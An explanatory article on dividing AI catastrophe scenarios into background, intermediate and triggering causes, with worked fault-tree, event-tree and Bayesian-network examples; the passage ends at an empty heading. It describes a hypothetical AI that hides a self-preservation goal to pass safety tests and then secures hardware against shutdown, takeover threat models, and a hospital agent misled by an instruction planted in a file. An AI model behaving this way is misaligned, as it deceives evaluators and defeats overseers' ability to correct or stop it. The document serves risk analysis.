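# Background, intermediate and triggering causes of AI catastrophe, and where to intervene

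## What does it mean to divide a catastrophe into background, intermediate and triggering causes?

An AI catastrophe is a very large-scale disaster caused at least partly by the development or use of artificial intelligence. Researchers and governments study the possibility through scenarios, which describe how present conditions could lead, step by step, to mass deaths or a loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. One way to organize a scenario is to sort its causes into stages. Competition might push developers to shorten their safety tests (a background cause). An unsafe system might then go into wide use, with access to power grids or laboratories (an intermediate cause). Finally, a malicious instruction or a software fault might start the harm (a triggering cause).

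People who sort causes this way mostly want to know where to intervene. A treaty between governments acts on background causes, a rule about deployment on intermediate causes, and a filter on malicious requests on triggering causes. No version of the scheme has become standard for AI, and authors differ over how many stages to count and what to call them. The idea is much older than AI, and historians, peacebuilders, epidemiologists and accident investigators have all tried it, with mixed results.

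### The three stages

A background cause is a lasting condition that makes many harmful events more likely without starting any one of them. It is also called a distal, underlying, root or structural cause. An intermediate cause is a state or event that turns background conditions into a concrete ability to do harm. A trigger is the event that starts the harm once the other conditions are in place; engineers often call it the initiating event. A pathway is an ordered set of these causes that leads from present conditions to a catastrophe.

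The First World War is a convenient example because its causes are familiar. By 1914 Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary and Italy, and France with Russia. Britain had settled its colonial disputes with France and Russia. Germany and Britain were competing to build battleships, and Austria-Hungary and Russia were competing for influence in the Balkans. These were background causes. They lasted for years or decades and made various possible wars more likely, such as one over Morocco in 1905 or 1911, without starting any of them.

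The next cause was the continental armies' plans to move millions of men by rail on fixed timetables. The German plan required attacking France through Belgium before Russia could finish assembling its forces. Because of these plans, a quarrel between two states could become a war among five within days. Then, on 28 June 1914, Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia a month later, Russia mobilised, and by 4 August Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain.

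The importance of the plans is an open question. A. J. P. Taylor put the railway timetables at the centre of his account in *War by Time-Table* (1969). Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, use the railways as an example of a technology that can do great harm while working exactly as intended, but note that historians and political scientists still argue over the railways' role.

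Even in this textbook case, a cause's stage depends on how we describe the cause and which event we count as the start of the harm. Princip's shots started a diplomatic crisis, but the first declaration of war came thirty days later. Anyone who thinks ministers in Vienna could easily have chosen otherwise will call their ultimatum of 23 July the trigger and the murder an intermediate cause. "Mobilisation" can also refer to causes at different stages, because the plans were in place long before June and the orders to carry them out came after the shooting.

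### Where the stages come from

The historian Lawrence Stone used a very similar scheme in *The Causes of the English Revolution* (1972) to explain how England came to civil war in 1642. He divided the causes by period into long-term preconditions (1529 to 1629), medium-term precipitants (1629 to 1639) and short-term triggers (1640 to 1642). These dates come from the contents page of the Routledge reissue, Stone (2017).

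It is doubtful that other historians followed Stone. Clare Jackson, who introduced the reissue, credits the book with permanently changing the study of seventeenth-century England. *Clare Jackson's introduction to the 2017 edition of Lawrence Stone* (2021), a blog review of her essay, disagrees. It finds no widespread adoption of Stone's analysis after 1972 and describes a reaction against it among historians who gave more room to short-term contingencies. Christianson (1976), in an article also titled *The Causes of the English Revolution*, granted that words such as "precipitants" and "triggers" suggest a wish to avoid inevitability, but held that Stone's interpretation makes sense only if one assumes the revolution was inevitable. Anyone who divides a future catastrophe into stages runs the same risk, because a story written backwards from the disaster makes each step seem bound to lead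 to the next.

Peacebuilders began dividing the causes of conflict into stages after evidence accumulated in the 1990s that aid could do damage in countries at war. Agencies responded with toolkits for analysing a conflict before working in it, according to *Definitions and concepts* by GSDRC, a research service for aid agencies. The United Nations' *Conflict Analysis Practice Note* (2016) has the closest match to the three stages: root causes or structural factors, proximate causes or "intermediate factors", and triggers. In its short example, the historic marginalisation of a group feeds a perception that the state delivers services unfairly. Public demonstrations follow, resulting in a corrupt state response and a spiral of violence.

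GSDRC's *Core elements* sorts the causes of conflict more by how quickly they change than by when they occur. Structural causes are long-term features of a society's norms, structures and policies, such as unequal land distribution or impunity. Proximate causes, such as the spread of arms, are more recent, change faster and can accentuate the structural ones. A trigger is a single event, such as an assassination, or even the anticipation of an event, that can change the intensity or direction of a conflict.

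The categories overlap. According to the United Nations note, an election may be a proximate cause of violence, a trigger of it, or a driver of peace. The labels also vary. CARE's *Suggested questions for a detailed conflict analysis* lists root causes and structural causes under separate headings, while GSDRC treats the two terms as synonyms. There is also little evidence that this kind of analysis improves results. GSDRC cites a review of 26 case studies by CDA Collaborative, a peacebuilding organisation, which found that some effective programmes had done very little analysis and some less effective ones had done a lot. One explanation was that practitioners often did the analysis but then failed to connect their strategy to it.

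People in public health picture the stages as a river. The sociologist John McKinlay made the image famous in 1975 with a colleague's story, reprinted in *Who the hell is upstream pushing them all in?* A man pulls one drowning person after another out of the water and is too busy to see who is throwing them in. Epidemiologists speak of upstream or distal causes of illness, such as poverty and poor housing, and downstream or proximal ones, such as smoking. *Evidence for Health III* describes a version with a middle layer, using diabetes as the example. Many people would name diet and exercise as the cause. Poverty and a lack of choice influence both, and for Aboriginal peoples in Canada, a further set of conditions contributes to the poverty.

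Accident investigators work in the opposite direction, from the accident back to its causes. The training slides *Learning From NASA Mishaps* show a tree in which the investigator asks why each earlier event occurred and why each condition was present, moving from the proximate cause through intermediate causes to root causes in the organisation. The slides also describe the usual mistake, which is to identify the part or person that failed, find the immediate cause and stop. The underlying causes then remain and can produce similar mishaps.

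NASA's inquiry into Boeing's Starliner spacecraft is a recent example. In Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, the agency's head, Jared Isaacman, says that investigations of thruster and propulsion trouble on Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights had "stopped short of the proximate or the direct cause" and either applied a fix or accepted an unexplained anomaly. The new inquiry named three root causes, the first of which was that NASA's management of Boeing was too hands-off for the agency to understand the spacecraft's systems properly.

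The word "proximate" can confuse readers who move between these fields, because the United Nations note uses it for the middle stage and NASA's slides use it for the last.

### Why one factor gets to be "the cause"

Singling out one cause of an event is an old philosophical problem. In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill considered a man who eats a certain dish and dies. People say that the dish killed him, but another man might have eaten it without harm, so the death also depended on the victim's constitution and his health that day. Mill concluded that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, including negative ones (nothing was present that would have prevented the death), and that ordinary speech selects one of them in a "capricious manner".

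J. L. Mackie gave the problem its best-known form in "Causes and Conditions" (1965). A house catches fire, and experts conclude that a short circuit caused it. On Mackie's analysis, they mean that the short circuit was an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a set of conditions that was itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the fire (an INUS condition). The short circuit was insufficient on its own because the house would not have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. The set was unnecessary because a fire could have started another way, such as from an overturned oil stove.

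Write A for the short circuit, B for the flammable material and C for a well-placed sprinkler. The ways in which the house can burn then form a list:

(A and B and not-C) or (D and E and not-F) or …

where D might be the overturned stove. The first bracket is sufficient for a fire. It is not necessary, because the second would do as well. Inside the first bracket every member is necessary to that bracket: take away A, and B with not-C burns nothing.

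But B, the flammable material, and not-C, the missing sprinkler, are INUS conditions of the fire just as A is. In 1914 the shots at Sarajevo were an INUS condition of the war, and arguably so were the alliances and the railway plans. Earlier crises over Bosnia and Morocco had ended without a general war, which suggests that the rivalries between the powers were not enough to cause one. But a different incident might have started the war if Princip had not. Logic alone does not rank these factors, so calling one of them "the cause" and the rest "conditions" is a choice, and so is deciding which of them to call the background.

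There can still be good reasons for singling out one cause. Mackie suggested that anyone who asks for a cause is looking for a difference within some range of cases, which he called a "causal field". Someone who asks why a man developed skin cancer may want to know why he has it now and did not have it before, or why he has it when other men with the same exposure to radiation do not. Radiation can explain the first difference but not the second, because all the men being compared were exposed to it. Ross and Kendler, in *Proximal and Distal Causes in Medicine*, make a similar point about epidemics. Access to clean water does far more than the biology of the infection to explain why cholera is more common in poorer groups, although the infection is what makes each patient ill. They favour an "interventionist" account, on which a factor is a cause if one can control the effect by changing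 it. That standard suits anyone looking for places to intervene, and it does not favour the last event in the chain.

People do tend to focus on the triggering cause. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* summarises experiments in which people drew stronger causal conclusions when an action involved personal force or physical contact, and judged the nearest cause to be less morally permissible. People may treat the trigger as "the" cause more because of how they assign blame than because of any view about prevention.

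The philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes comes closer to the stages. In an example from his 1993 paper "Mental Events as Structuring Causes of Behavior", a terrorist plants a bomb in a general's car, and some days later the general turns the ignition key and dies. Turning the key is the *triggering cause*, which explains why the explosion happened at that moment. The terrorist's work is the *structuring cause*, which explains why turning the key set off a bomb instead of just starting the engine. Similarly, the assassination in 1914 helps explain why war came that summer, and the alliances and plans explain how a murder in Bosnia could bring German troops into Belgium.

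Dretske, however, distinguished only two kinds of cause, and his structuring causes include both background and intermediate ones. Wiring a bomb to a car is an intermediate cause because it is a specific act that creates a specific ability to kill. The political hatred behind it would be a background cause.

### Early, distant and lasting

"Background" suggests that a cause is old, remote and permanent, but a cause can be one of these without being the others. The epidemiologist Nancy Krieger, in *Proximal, distal, and the politics of causation* (2008), argued that "proximal" and "distal" conflate space, time, level and causal strength, and proposed dropping both words. Frakt, in *The Proximal/Distal Paradigm*, reproduces her example of a cigarette, which carries carcinogens into the lung as it burns and is, at the same time, a profitable product that depends on marketing, taxation, farm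 labour and trade agreements. McKinlay's river story has caused the same confusion. *Framing action to reduce health inequalities* reports an objection by a scholar named Lundberg that the story was originally about when to act (before people fall in), and only later came to stand for the difference between large social causes and small personal ones.

Ross and Kendler accept much of this but would keep the words, so long as writers say which ordering they mean. Their clearest example is stomach cancer. A person carries certain gene variants from conception and eats processed meat years later, so the genes come first in time. But the genes are not upstream of the diet, because they do not act through it. Each affects the risk even when the other is held fixed, so the two causes run in parallel.

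A variation on Mackie's house fire separates all three properties. Suppose an electrician damaged a wire inside a wall thirty years ago. Last month the town council voted to end fire inspections, so no inspector came to tell the owner to clear away the boxes stacked against that wall. Tonight a power surge shorts the damaged wire, and the boxes catch fire.

| Cause | When it began | Links between it and the fire | How long it lasted |
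|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged wire | Thirty years ago | One (the short circuit) | Thirty years |
| Council vote | Last month | Two (no inspection, boxes left in place) | One evening |
| Power surge | Tonight | One (the short circuit) | An instant |

The oldest cause on the list is the same number of causal links from the fire as the newest. The most remote cause, the vote, is only a month old. The vote took one evening, but the policy it created is still in effect.

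Of the three properties, duration matters most for telling the stages apart, and date matters least. A background cause lasts and bears on many possible harms, while a trigger is an event. Because a background cause is a lasting condition, it is still there to change, so a reader who takes "background" to mean "long ago" will wrongly conclude that it is too late to do anything. The council's vote affected every house in town, which shows that a cause can be many links away from a harm without its influence being weak.

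### Misuse, accident and structural risk

Writers on AI also sort risks into misuse, accident and structural risks, a division that cuts across the three causal stages. Zwetsloot and Dafoe define misuse risk as the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, and their examples include fake video used for political disruption. Accident risk covers harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings. Structural risk arises from incentives and circumstances, and can exist without anyone misusing AI or any system malfunctioning. Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the structural perspective because they thought the misuse and accident perspectives tend to look only at the last step in a causal chain.

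A single event can involve more than one of these. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Early commentary blamed its vision system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to later findings that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, counts the crash as partly an accident and partly the product of bad incentives, and concludes that "structural" is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk. On that reading, it makes sense to ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, but not what share of AI risk is structural.

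Structural causes are often background causes, and misuse or malfunction is often the trigger. But "misuse", "accident" and "structural" describe what went wrong (malice, error or incentives), while the stages describe where on the pathway it went wrong. In one of Whittlestone's examples, reputational rewards and publication requirements encourage researchers to release language models or the techniques for training them, the models spread, and somebody uses one to produce misinformation in bulk. The background cause is structural, the intermediate cause is the spread of the models, and the trigger is misuse.

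### Catastrophe and existential catastrophe

How much harm counts as a catastrophe is a matter of convention. In the introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković counted an event that kills ten million people as a catastrophe, but not one that kills ten thousand, and they did not classify events in between. The term "existential catastrophe" is narrower and covers only human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The First World War killed well over ten million people but was not existential, because it left humanity's long-term prospects open.

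An existential catastrophe differs from other catastrophes in permanence as well as size. Unless the harm kills everyone outright, a pathway to existential catastrophe must therefore include a further stage after the initial catastrophe, in which the survivors never recover.

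## How do the main scenarios of AI catastrophe divide into stages?

Three scenarios recur in writing about AI catastrophe: an AI system takes power from people, people use AI to carry out a mass-casualty attack, or a failure spreads through infrastructure that depends on AI. All three need another stage after the trigger, in which local harm becomes global, because the trigger starts the harm but doesn't determine how large it becomes. This stage works differently in each scenario.

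### Takeover by a misaligned system

A misaligned system pursues goals its designers did not intend. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a system to plan long, open-ended tasks. It tests the system for known faults, such as taking more power than a task requires, and retrains it until it passes. The training teaches the system to pass the tests but leaves in place a goal of keeping itself running. The company concludes that the system is safe and deploys it. Because the system is helpful, users give it more power and supervise it less, until so many people depend on it that shutting it down would be extremely disruptive. The system then starts securing some of its hardware against shutdown. By the time anyone notices, stopping it is difficult or impossible.

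The background conditions are mostly not part of the story. Hendrycks and colleagues give them as premises elsewhere in the paper: there will be strong incentives to build powerful AI agents, and perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones that still look attractive to deploy. The intermediate states are the hidden goal, the misleading test results, the deployment and the growing dependence. The trigger is the system's first move against shutdown.

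The system acts once people depend on it enough, so the trigger is an intermediate state passing some threshold rather than an outside event. By then the system is in wide use, so most of the step from local to global has happened before it does anything visibly harmful. People would have little time between the first sign of trouble and a global problem.

Some maps of AI takeover list the conditions for it instead of describing a sequence of events. Developers must build a very capable system, fail to align it in advance, and fail to correct it as problems appear. The system must also gain a "decisive strategic advantage", or enough power to neutralise any opposition. In one branch of this scenario, a system that obeys its owners perfectly gives them the decisive advantage, so a takeover does not strictly require misalignment. In another, nobody gets that far ahead, but many systems together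 gain influence while people gradually lose theirs. Fast progress raises the risk at several points, since it leaves less time for corrections and widens the leader's lead. Fault trees, such as one by the risk researchers Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, organise conditions like these so that analysts can assign probabilities to them.

Maps of AI takeover often stop before the catastrophe. *Paths to failure*, a map that O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues made at the research programme AI Safety Camp, follows each path only until an AI becomes uncontrollable. It lists as an assumption that existential catastrophe follows, because the states of the world an AI could aim for vastly outnumber those that preserve human values. But the number of possible goals is weak evidence about which goals training produces.

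### A mass-casualty attack by people using AI

In March 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. Some background conditions for such attacks have nothing to do with AI. A few people want to kill on a large scale, and biotechnology keeps getting cheaper. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. Competition between AI developers is another background condition, because it can lead them to release models with weak safeguards.

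The intermediate states are a model that can help with dangerous work, an attacker who has access to it, and a real increase in what that attacker can do, which researchers call "uplift". The trigger is the release of the weapon.

The size of the harm then depends more on the weapon and the public-health response than on AI. The Tokyo attack was confined to Tokyo because a nerve agent does not reproduce, but a pathogen can spread from person to person. The Omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about one in four Americans and one in two Europeans within 100 days of its detection, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Two attacks could therefore share every stage up to the trigger and still kill vastly different numbers of people.

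Uplift is the link where AI makes the difference, and it is easy to overstate. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that measuring it requires a comparison, for example between similar users with AI and with conventional sources. Better performance on biology questions does not show that someone would succeed in a laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI assistants could give orders of magnitude more people the necessary skills, and so raise the risk by orders of magnitude. That follows only if most would-be attackers are held back by a lack of skill. If they are held back by equipment, materials or organisation instead, the same AI assistance would add much less risk.

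### A failure that spreads through infrastructure

Suppose electricity companies in several countries use the same AI model to balance supply and demand. The model works well, so the companies close their manual control rooms to save money. A routine update then introduces a fault that only matters in a rare kind of cold spell. When the cold spell arrives, the model makes the same mistake everywhere and the grids fail. The phone networks lose power, so repair crews cannot coordinate and the blackout lasts much longer.

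The background conditions are the pressure to cut costs and the dependence of essential services on one another. The intermediate states are the shared model, its authority to act without approval, the loss of the manual fallback and the faulty update. The trigger is the cold spell. If the update had caused the blackout within minutes, we would call the update the trigger.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two mechanisms, both present in this example. The grids fail together because they share a weakness, which engineers call a common-mode failure. The failure propagates to the phone networks because they need electricity. A common-mode failure can be large from the start, with no separate step from local to global. Propagation begins in one place, and backup power or an alternative supplier can interrupt it.

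The blackout also makes it harder to respond. A country may have enough engineers and spare parts but be unable to get them where they are needed. Switching off the faulty model might stop further mistakes, but it would not restore the power, and the companies no longer have another way to run the grid.

This scenario doesn't require anyone to be malicious or the model to pursue a goal of its own. O'Connell and colleagues include a similar path on their map, in which an AI-controlled hacking attack destroys more than anyone intended, including most network-connected infrastructure, and civilisation collapses. How plausible this is depends on facts about real networks. Sienicki and Sienicki cite models in which failures cascade between coupled networks, but note that applying them to real infrastructure requires evidence about its dependencies and protections.

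### How published schemes divide the same events

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the causes of AI catastrophe into malicious use (intentional), AI races (environmental or structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). These categories group causes by kind, so they do not put events in order. The attack falls under malicious use and the takeover under rogue AIs. The blackout falls under both AI races and organisational risks, because competition encouraged the dependence and poor safety practice let the faulty update through.

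The scenarios can also be divided by stages in the life of an AI system. Training creates risks of misalignment, deployment creates risks of misuse, and the spread of AI through the economy creates systemic risks, while competition adds pressure at every stage. Each of our three scenarios has its own stage, but these are stages in the technology's development, and the catastrophes need not happen in the same order. A system too weak to take over might still help an attacker, and a flaw that begins in training may do no harm until years after deployment.

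Michael Aird's causal diagrams for Convergence Analysis, a research group, come closer to a true sequence. In them, someone develops hazardous information, it spreads, and someone uses it. A harmful event follows, then the collapse of civilisation, then an existential catastrophe. Aird's main example is a bioengineered pathogen, but using the information can also mean running an AI system outside the laboratory.

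The diagrams are most useful for showing shortcuts, where a catastrophe skips one or more stages. Military scientists might release a pathogen they developed themselves, so the information would not need to spread. A laboratory accident requires neither the spread of information nor deliberate use. An extreme event, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth uninhabitable, would skip the period of collapse. Each shortcut bypasses some safeguards. Stricter publication norms do not prevent laboratory leaks, and seed banks do not help if nobody survives. Aird did not design the diagrams for slow catastrophes, feedback loops or interactions between risks, so they suit the attack better than the blackout.

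Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, borrows terms from risk management and safety engineering. For an attack with a biological or chemical weapon, the *hazard* is a model with the relevant capabilities, the *event* is the release of the weapon, and the *consequence* is mass injury and death. This scheme also has three parts, but it starts with what we have been calling an intermediate cause. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) starts with intermediate causes too. Its pathways to the risks named in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI consist of a model's capabilities and propensities. The pathway to loss of control, for instance, includes misalignment, power-seeking and the ability to self-replicate.

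Sienicki and Sienicki put most of their stages after the harm begins. First, a hazardous process involving AI has real-world effects. The effects then spread, attempts to intervene fail, and the result is a civilisation-scale catastrophe. If preservation and recovery also fail, the catastrophe becomes existential. Their first stage includes everything this section has counted as background or intermediate.

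They also describe barriers, which are safeguards that must fail before a pathway can continue. For a misaligned system they list technical alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and preservation or recovery. The takeover story from Hendrycks and colleagues passes through nearly all of them:

- Alignment fails when training leaves the system with the wrong goal.
- Evaluation fails when the tests miss it.
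- Governance fails when the company deploys the system on the strength of those tests.
- Containment fails when users give the system more power. It never has to escape, because people hand over the access.
- Intervention fails when shutdown has become too costly.

The story ends before recovery could begin. Sienicki and Sienicki do not claim that barriers fail in a fixed order, or that every pathway meets all of them. An attacker's AI may do exactly what the attacker asks, so that no failure of alignment is involved. Evaluation may also find the danger without preventing it, if the company deploys the system anyway.

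### What changes when a cause moves to another stage

In their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues call all four of their sources of risk, including AI races, "proximate causes". Other writers treat competitive pressure as a root cause. Sienicki and Sienicki say it "often operates through other mechanisms rather than as a separate initiating event", by affecting how carefully developers test a system or how soon they deploy it.

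The label "proximate" fits poorly with one of the paper's own examples. In it, a race between companies leads one of them to spend less on information security, its AI system leaks, and someone with malicious intent obtains it. The race is the most distant cause in that chain, so "proximate" probably means little more than "main" here.

A better reason to disagree about which stage AI races belong to is that the phrase "AI race" covers both a rivalry and the events within it. Rivalry between two militaries can last for decades and is a background cause. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that armies will automate their responses, so that an accident could grow into a war before people have time to step in. An automated retaliation would be a trigger, or very close to one.

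Classifying a cause under a different stage changes what we need to show, though not how likely a catastrophe is. To call a race between developers the trigger, we must show that competition set off a particular harm. It is enough for a background cause that competition makes dangerous intermediate states more common, which we could perhaps show by comparing how long developers test their systems when rivals are close behind and when they are not.

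How we classify races also affects how much we expect to gain by ending them. If races are one source of risk beside three others, ending them seems to remove one share of the total. If they are in the background of the other three, ending them would also reduce malicious use, accidents and loss of control. The paper's examples support the second reading, which a reader who saw only the list of four would probably miss.

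Model capabilities raise a similar issue. Chin concedes "some subjectivity" in separating hazards from other sources of risk. The scheme counts capabilities as hazards because they can serve good or bad ends, and this also matches what leading developers test for. That is reasonable for a developer deciding what to test, but an analyst who starts with a finished model can easily forget to ask why the company built it or released it so soon.

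### Why each link needs its own evidence

Sienicki and Sienicki write of their sequence that "each arrow requires a separate empirical or theoretical argument." For example, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers adapted a drug-design AI to look for toxic molecules, and within six hours it had proposed 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. This is strong evidence that AI can suggest such molecules, but not that an attacker could make them, use them or kill large numbers of people with them. Each of those steps could fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

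The opposite mistake is to treat a weak link in the causal chain as proof of safety. A reliable safeguard at one step blocks the pathways that pass through it, but others may bypass it, as Aird's shortcuts illustrate.

Some scenarios are also much easier to study than others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses one developer that identifies the critical steps in major misuse scenarios and tries to block them. For loss of control, the same developer says that exact scenarios are "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". The paper still calls for the developer to publish risk models for loss of control. That seems right, because nobody can check the links in a scenario until someone writes them down.

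Researchers can measure some links without waiting for a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest estimating how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, and how often an intervention then works. The later links are harder to measure. For example, researchers cannot use recovery from a local blackout to estimate how often civilisation would recover from a global one.

The link from catastrophe to extinction has the least direct evidence. People live in many different places and circumstances, and some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster, so an argument for extinction has to explain why no one would survive. Sienicki and Sienicki list two other existential outcomes, an irreversible collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. An argument for either has to explain why recovery would be impossible. Showing that people would fail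 to recover within fifty years would not be enough, because they might recover later.

Let *C* be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation and *E* an existential catastrophe. Let *Q* be the probability of avoiding *E* if *C* happens. Then:

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*)

Suppose, for illustration, that P(*C*) is 10% and *Q* is 99%. The first term is then 0.1%. New evidence of severe disruption might double P(*C*) to 20%, and the first term to 0.2%. But at that same P(*C*), someone who thinks *Q* is 50% would put the first term at 10%, and evidence about disruption alone cannot show which estimate of *Q* is right. The last term covers existential catastrophes with no sudden disaster, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human influence.

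A recent dispute concerns this last link. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, looked for ways AI could cause human extinction. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* summarises their finding as "possible but extremely difficult", with pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, made the case in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replied that an AI which had taken control would not need to hurry, since it could have billions of years to kill everyone. It added that historical genocides show that whoever controls a population can kill it without advanced technology.

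The reply is a good argument against the idea that extinction requires one overwhelming blow, but it depends on people never regaining control, which itself needs evidence. It also applies only to takeover. A pathogen or a blackout cannot deliberately pursue survivors, so in the other two scenarios something else would have to explain why nobody lived through it or why the survivors never recovered.

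The table sets the three scenarios side by side.

| Stage | Takeover by a misaligned system | Mass-casualty attack using AI | Failure through infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background conditions | Competition; strong incentives to build powerful agents; no reliable way to control them | People who want to kill on a large scale; cheaper biotechnology; competition between developers | Pressure to cut costs; essential services that depend on one another |
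| Intermediate states | Hidden goal; misleading tests; wide deployment; dependence on the system | Capable model; attacker with access to it; real uplift | Shared AI model with authority to act; undetected fault; no manual fallback |
| Trigger | The system's first move against shutdown | Release of the weapon | Conditions that expose the fault, such as a rare cold spell |
| From local to global harm | Mostly complete before the trigger, because the system is already in wide use | Contagion, if the weapon is a pathogen that spreads between people | Many sites fail together, or one failure spreads to other services |
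| What an existential catastrophe would still require | People never regain control | Nobody survives, or the survivors never recover | Nobody survives, or the survivors never recover |

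## How is a staged scenario turned into a risk model?

An analyst turns a staged scenario into a risk model by listing the events that would have to combine for the harm to occur and the safeguards that could interrupt them. Many risk models also include an estimate of how likely each event is.

Nuclear engineers were the first to turn staged scenarios into risk models on a large scale. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts broke a reactor accident down into smaller events, assigned a probability to each, and combined the probabilities using diagrams called fault trees and event trees. Three years later, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis accepted the method but concluded that the study had understated its uncertainty.

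### Fault trees

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to maintain its computers. The hospital worries that the agent might delete patients' medication records. The agent could issue the delete command because it misreads a routine clean-up task (A) or because an attacker has planted an instruction in a file it reads (B).

Two safeguards are meant to prevent the deletion. The agent's account should not have permission to delete live records, and a technician should check any large deletion before it runs. Let C be a mistake in the permission settings and D be the technician approving the command in error.

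A fault tree starts from the unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate means that everything below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of the things below it is enough. With T for the deletion of the records, the hospital's tree is:

T = (A or B) and C and D

A *minimal cut set* is a combination of events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. The hospital's tree has the minimal cut sets {A, C, D} and {B, C, D}. Each corresponds to one bracket in Mackie's list of the ways a house can burn down.

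The hospital can use these sets before it has any numbers. C and D appear in both, so a perfect fix to either safeguard would protect the records however the command arose. A perfect filter against planted instructions would block only one set. Each set contains three events, so no single failure is enough to harm the records. If the hospital saved money by no longer using the technician, each set would shrink to two events.

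To get the probability of the top event, we need a probability for each event at the bottom. Suppose A has a 10% chance of happening in a given year and B a 5% chance. When a delete command arrives, there is a 20% chance that the permissions are wrong and a 10% chance that the technician approves it. (All of these numbers are invented.) If the events are independent, we multiply at an AND gate. At an OR gate, we work out the chance that none of the events happens and subtract it from one:

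P(A or B) = 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 0.145

P(T) = 0.145 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.0029

The hospital should expect to lose its live records about once every 345 years. The cut sets give the same answer. {A, C, D} has a probability of 0.002 and {B, C, D} 0.001. Adding them double-counts the case where A and B both happen, so we subtract 0.0001 to get 0.0029.

### Event trees and bow-ties

An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. Suppose the agent has just deleted the records. An alarm should alert the staff within an hour so they can restore the records from a backup. The alarm works 90% of the time. If the alarm works, the backup works 95% of the time. If the alarm fails, the backup works only 50% of the time, because the nightly copy may overwrite the good records with the damaged ones.

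| Alarm | Backup | Probability, given the deletion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 | Short interruption |
| Works | Fails | 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 | Records lost for good |
| Fails | Works | 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.050 | Long interruption |
| Fails | Fails | 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.050 | Records lost for good |

The probabilities of the two bad branches add up to 0.095. Multiplying this by the 0.0029 from the fault tree gives the hospital's chance of permanently losing the records, which is about 0.00028 a year, or once in 3,600 years. The backup's two success rates are conditional probabilities, because each depends on what happened to the alarm. An analyst who used 95% in both rows would put the chance of permanent loss at about half its true value.

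A bow-tie diagram joins the two trees. The deletion is in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Controls on the left are preventive (the permission settings and the technician), and those on the right are protective (the alarm and the backup). People often draw bow-ties without numbers, to check that each cause and each consequence has at least one control.

The deletion is the triggering cause. The left side of the bow-tie shows the causes that come before it, and the right side shows what determines how large the harm becomes. Background causes are harder to place, and an ordinary fault tree has no natural place for them. For example, pressure to cut the hospital's IT budget would not directly delete anything, but it could make several of the events on the left more likely at once.

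### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can include background causes directly. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and a table gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised the method.

Suppose there is a 25% chance that the hospital is short of IT staff this year, and that a shortage weakens both of the safeguards against deletion:

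| | Short of staff | Fully staffed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission settings are wrong | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Technician approves in error | 25% | 5% | 10% |

The averages are the figures we used in the fault tree. But the two safeguards now tend to fail in the same years:

P(C and D) = (0.25 × 0.50 × 0.25) + (0.75 × 0.10 × 0.05) = 0.035

The fault tree implied 0.02. The chance of deletion rises from 0.0029 to about 0.0051, even though the estimated average reliability of each safeguard is unchanged.

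New evidence can also change the network's probabilities. If an inspector finds that the permission settings are wrong, the chance that the hospital is short of staff rises from 25% to 62.5%. The chance that the technician would approve a bad command then rises from 10% to 17.5%, even though the inspector has learned nothing directly about the technician.

Bayesian networks have their own drawbacks. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table with 1,024 rows, which somebody has to fill in. Jackson and colleagues note that standard networks also cannot contain loops. If a staff shortage led to more incidents, and the incidents led more staff to resign, the analyst would need an extended version of the method.

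### A fault tree for superintelligence

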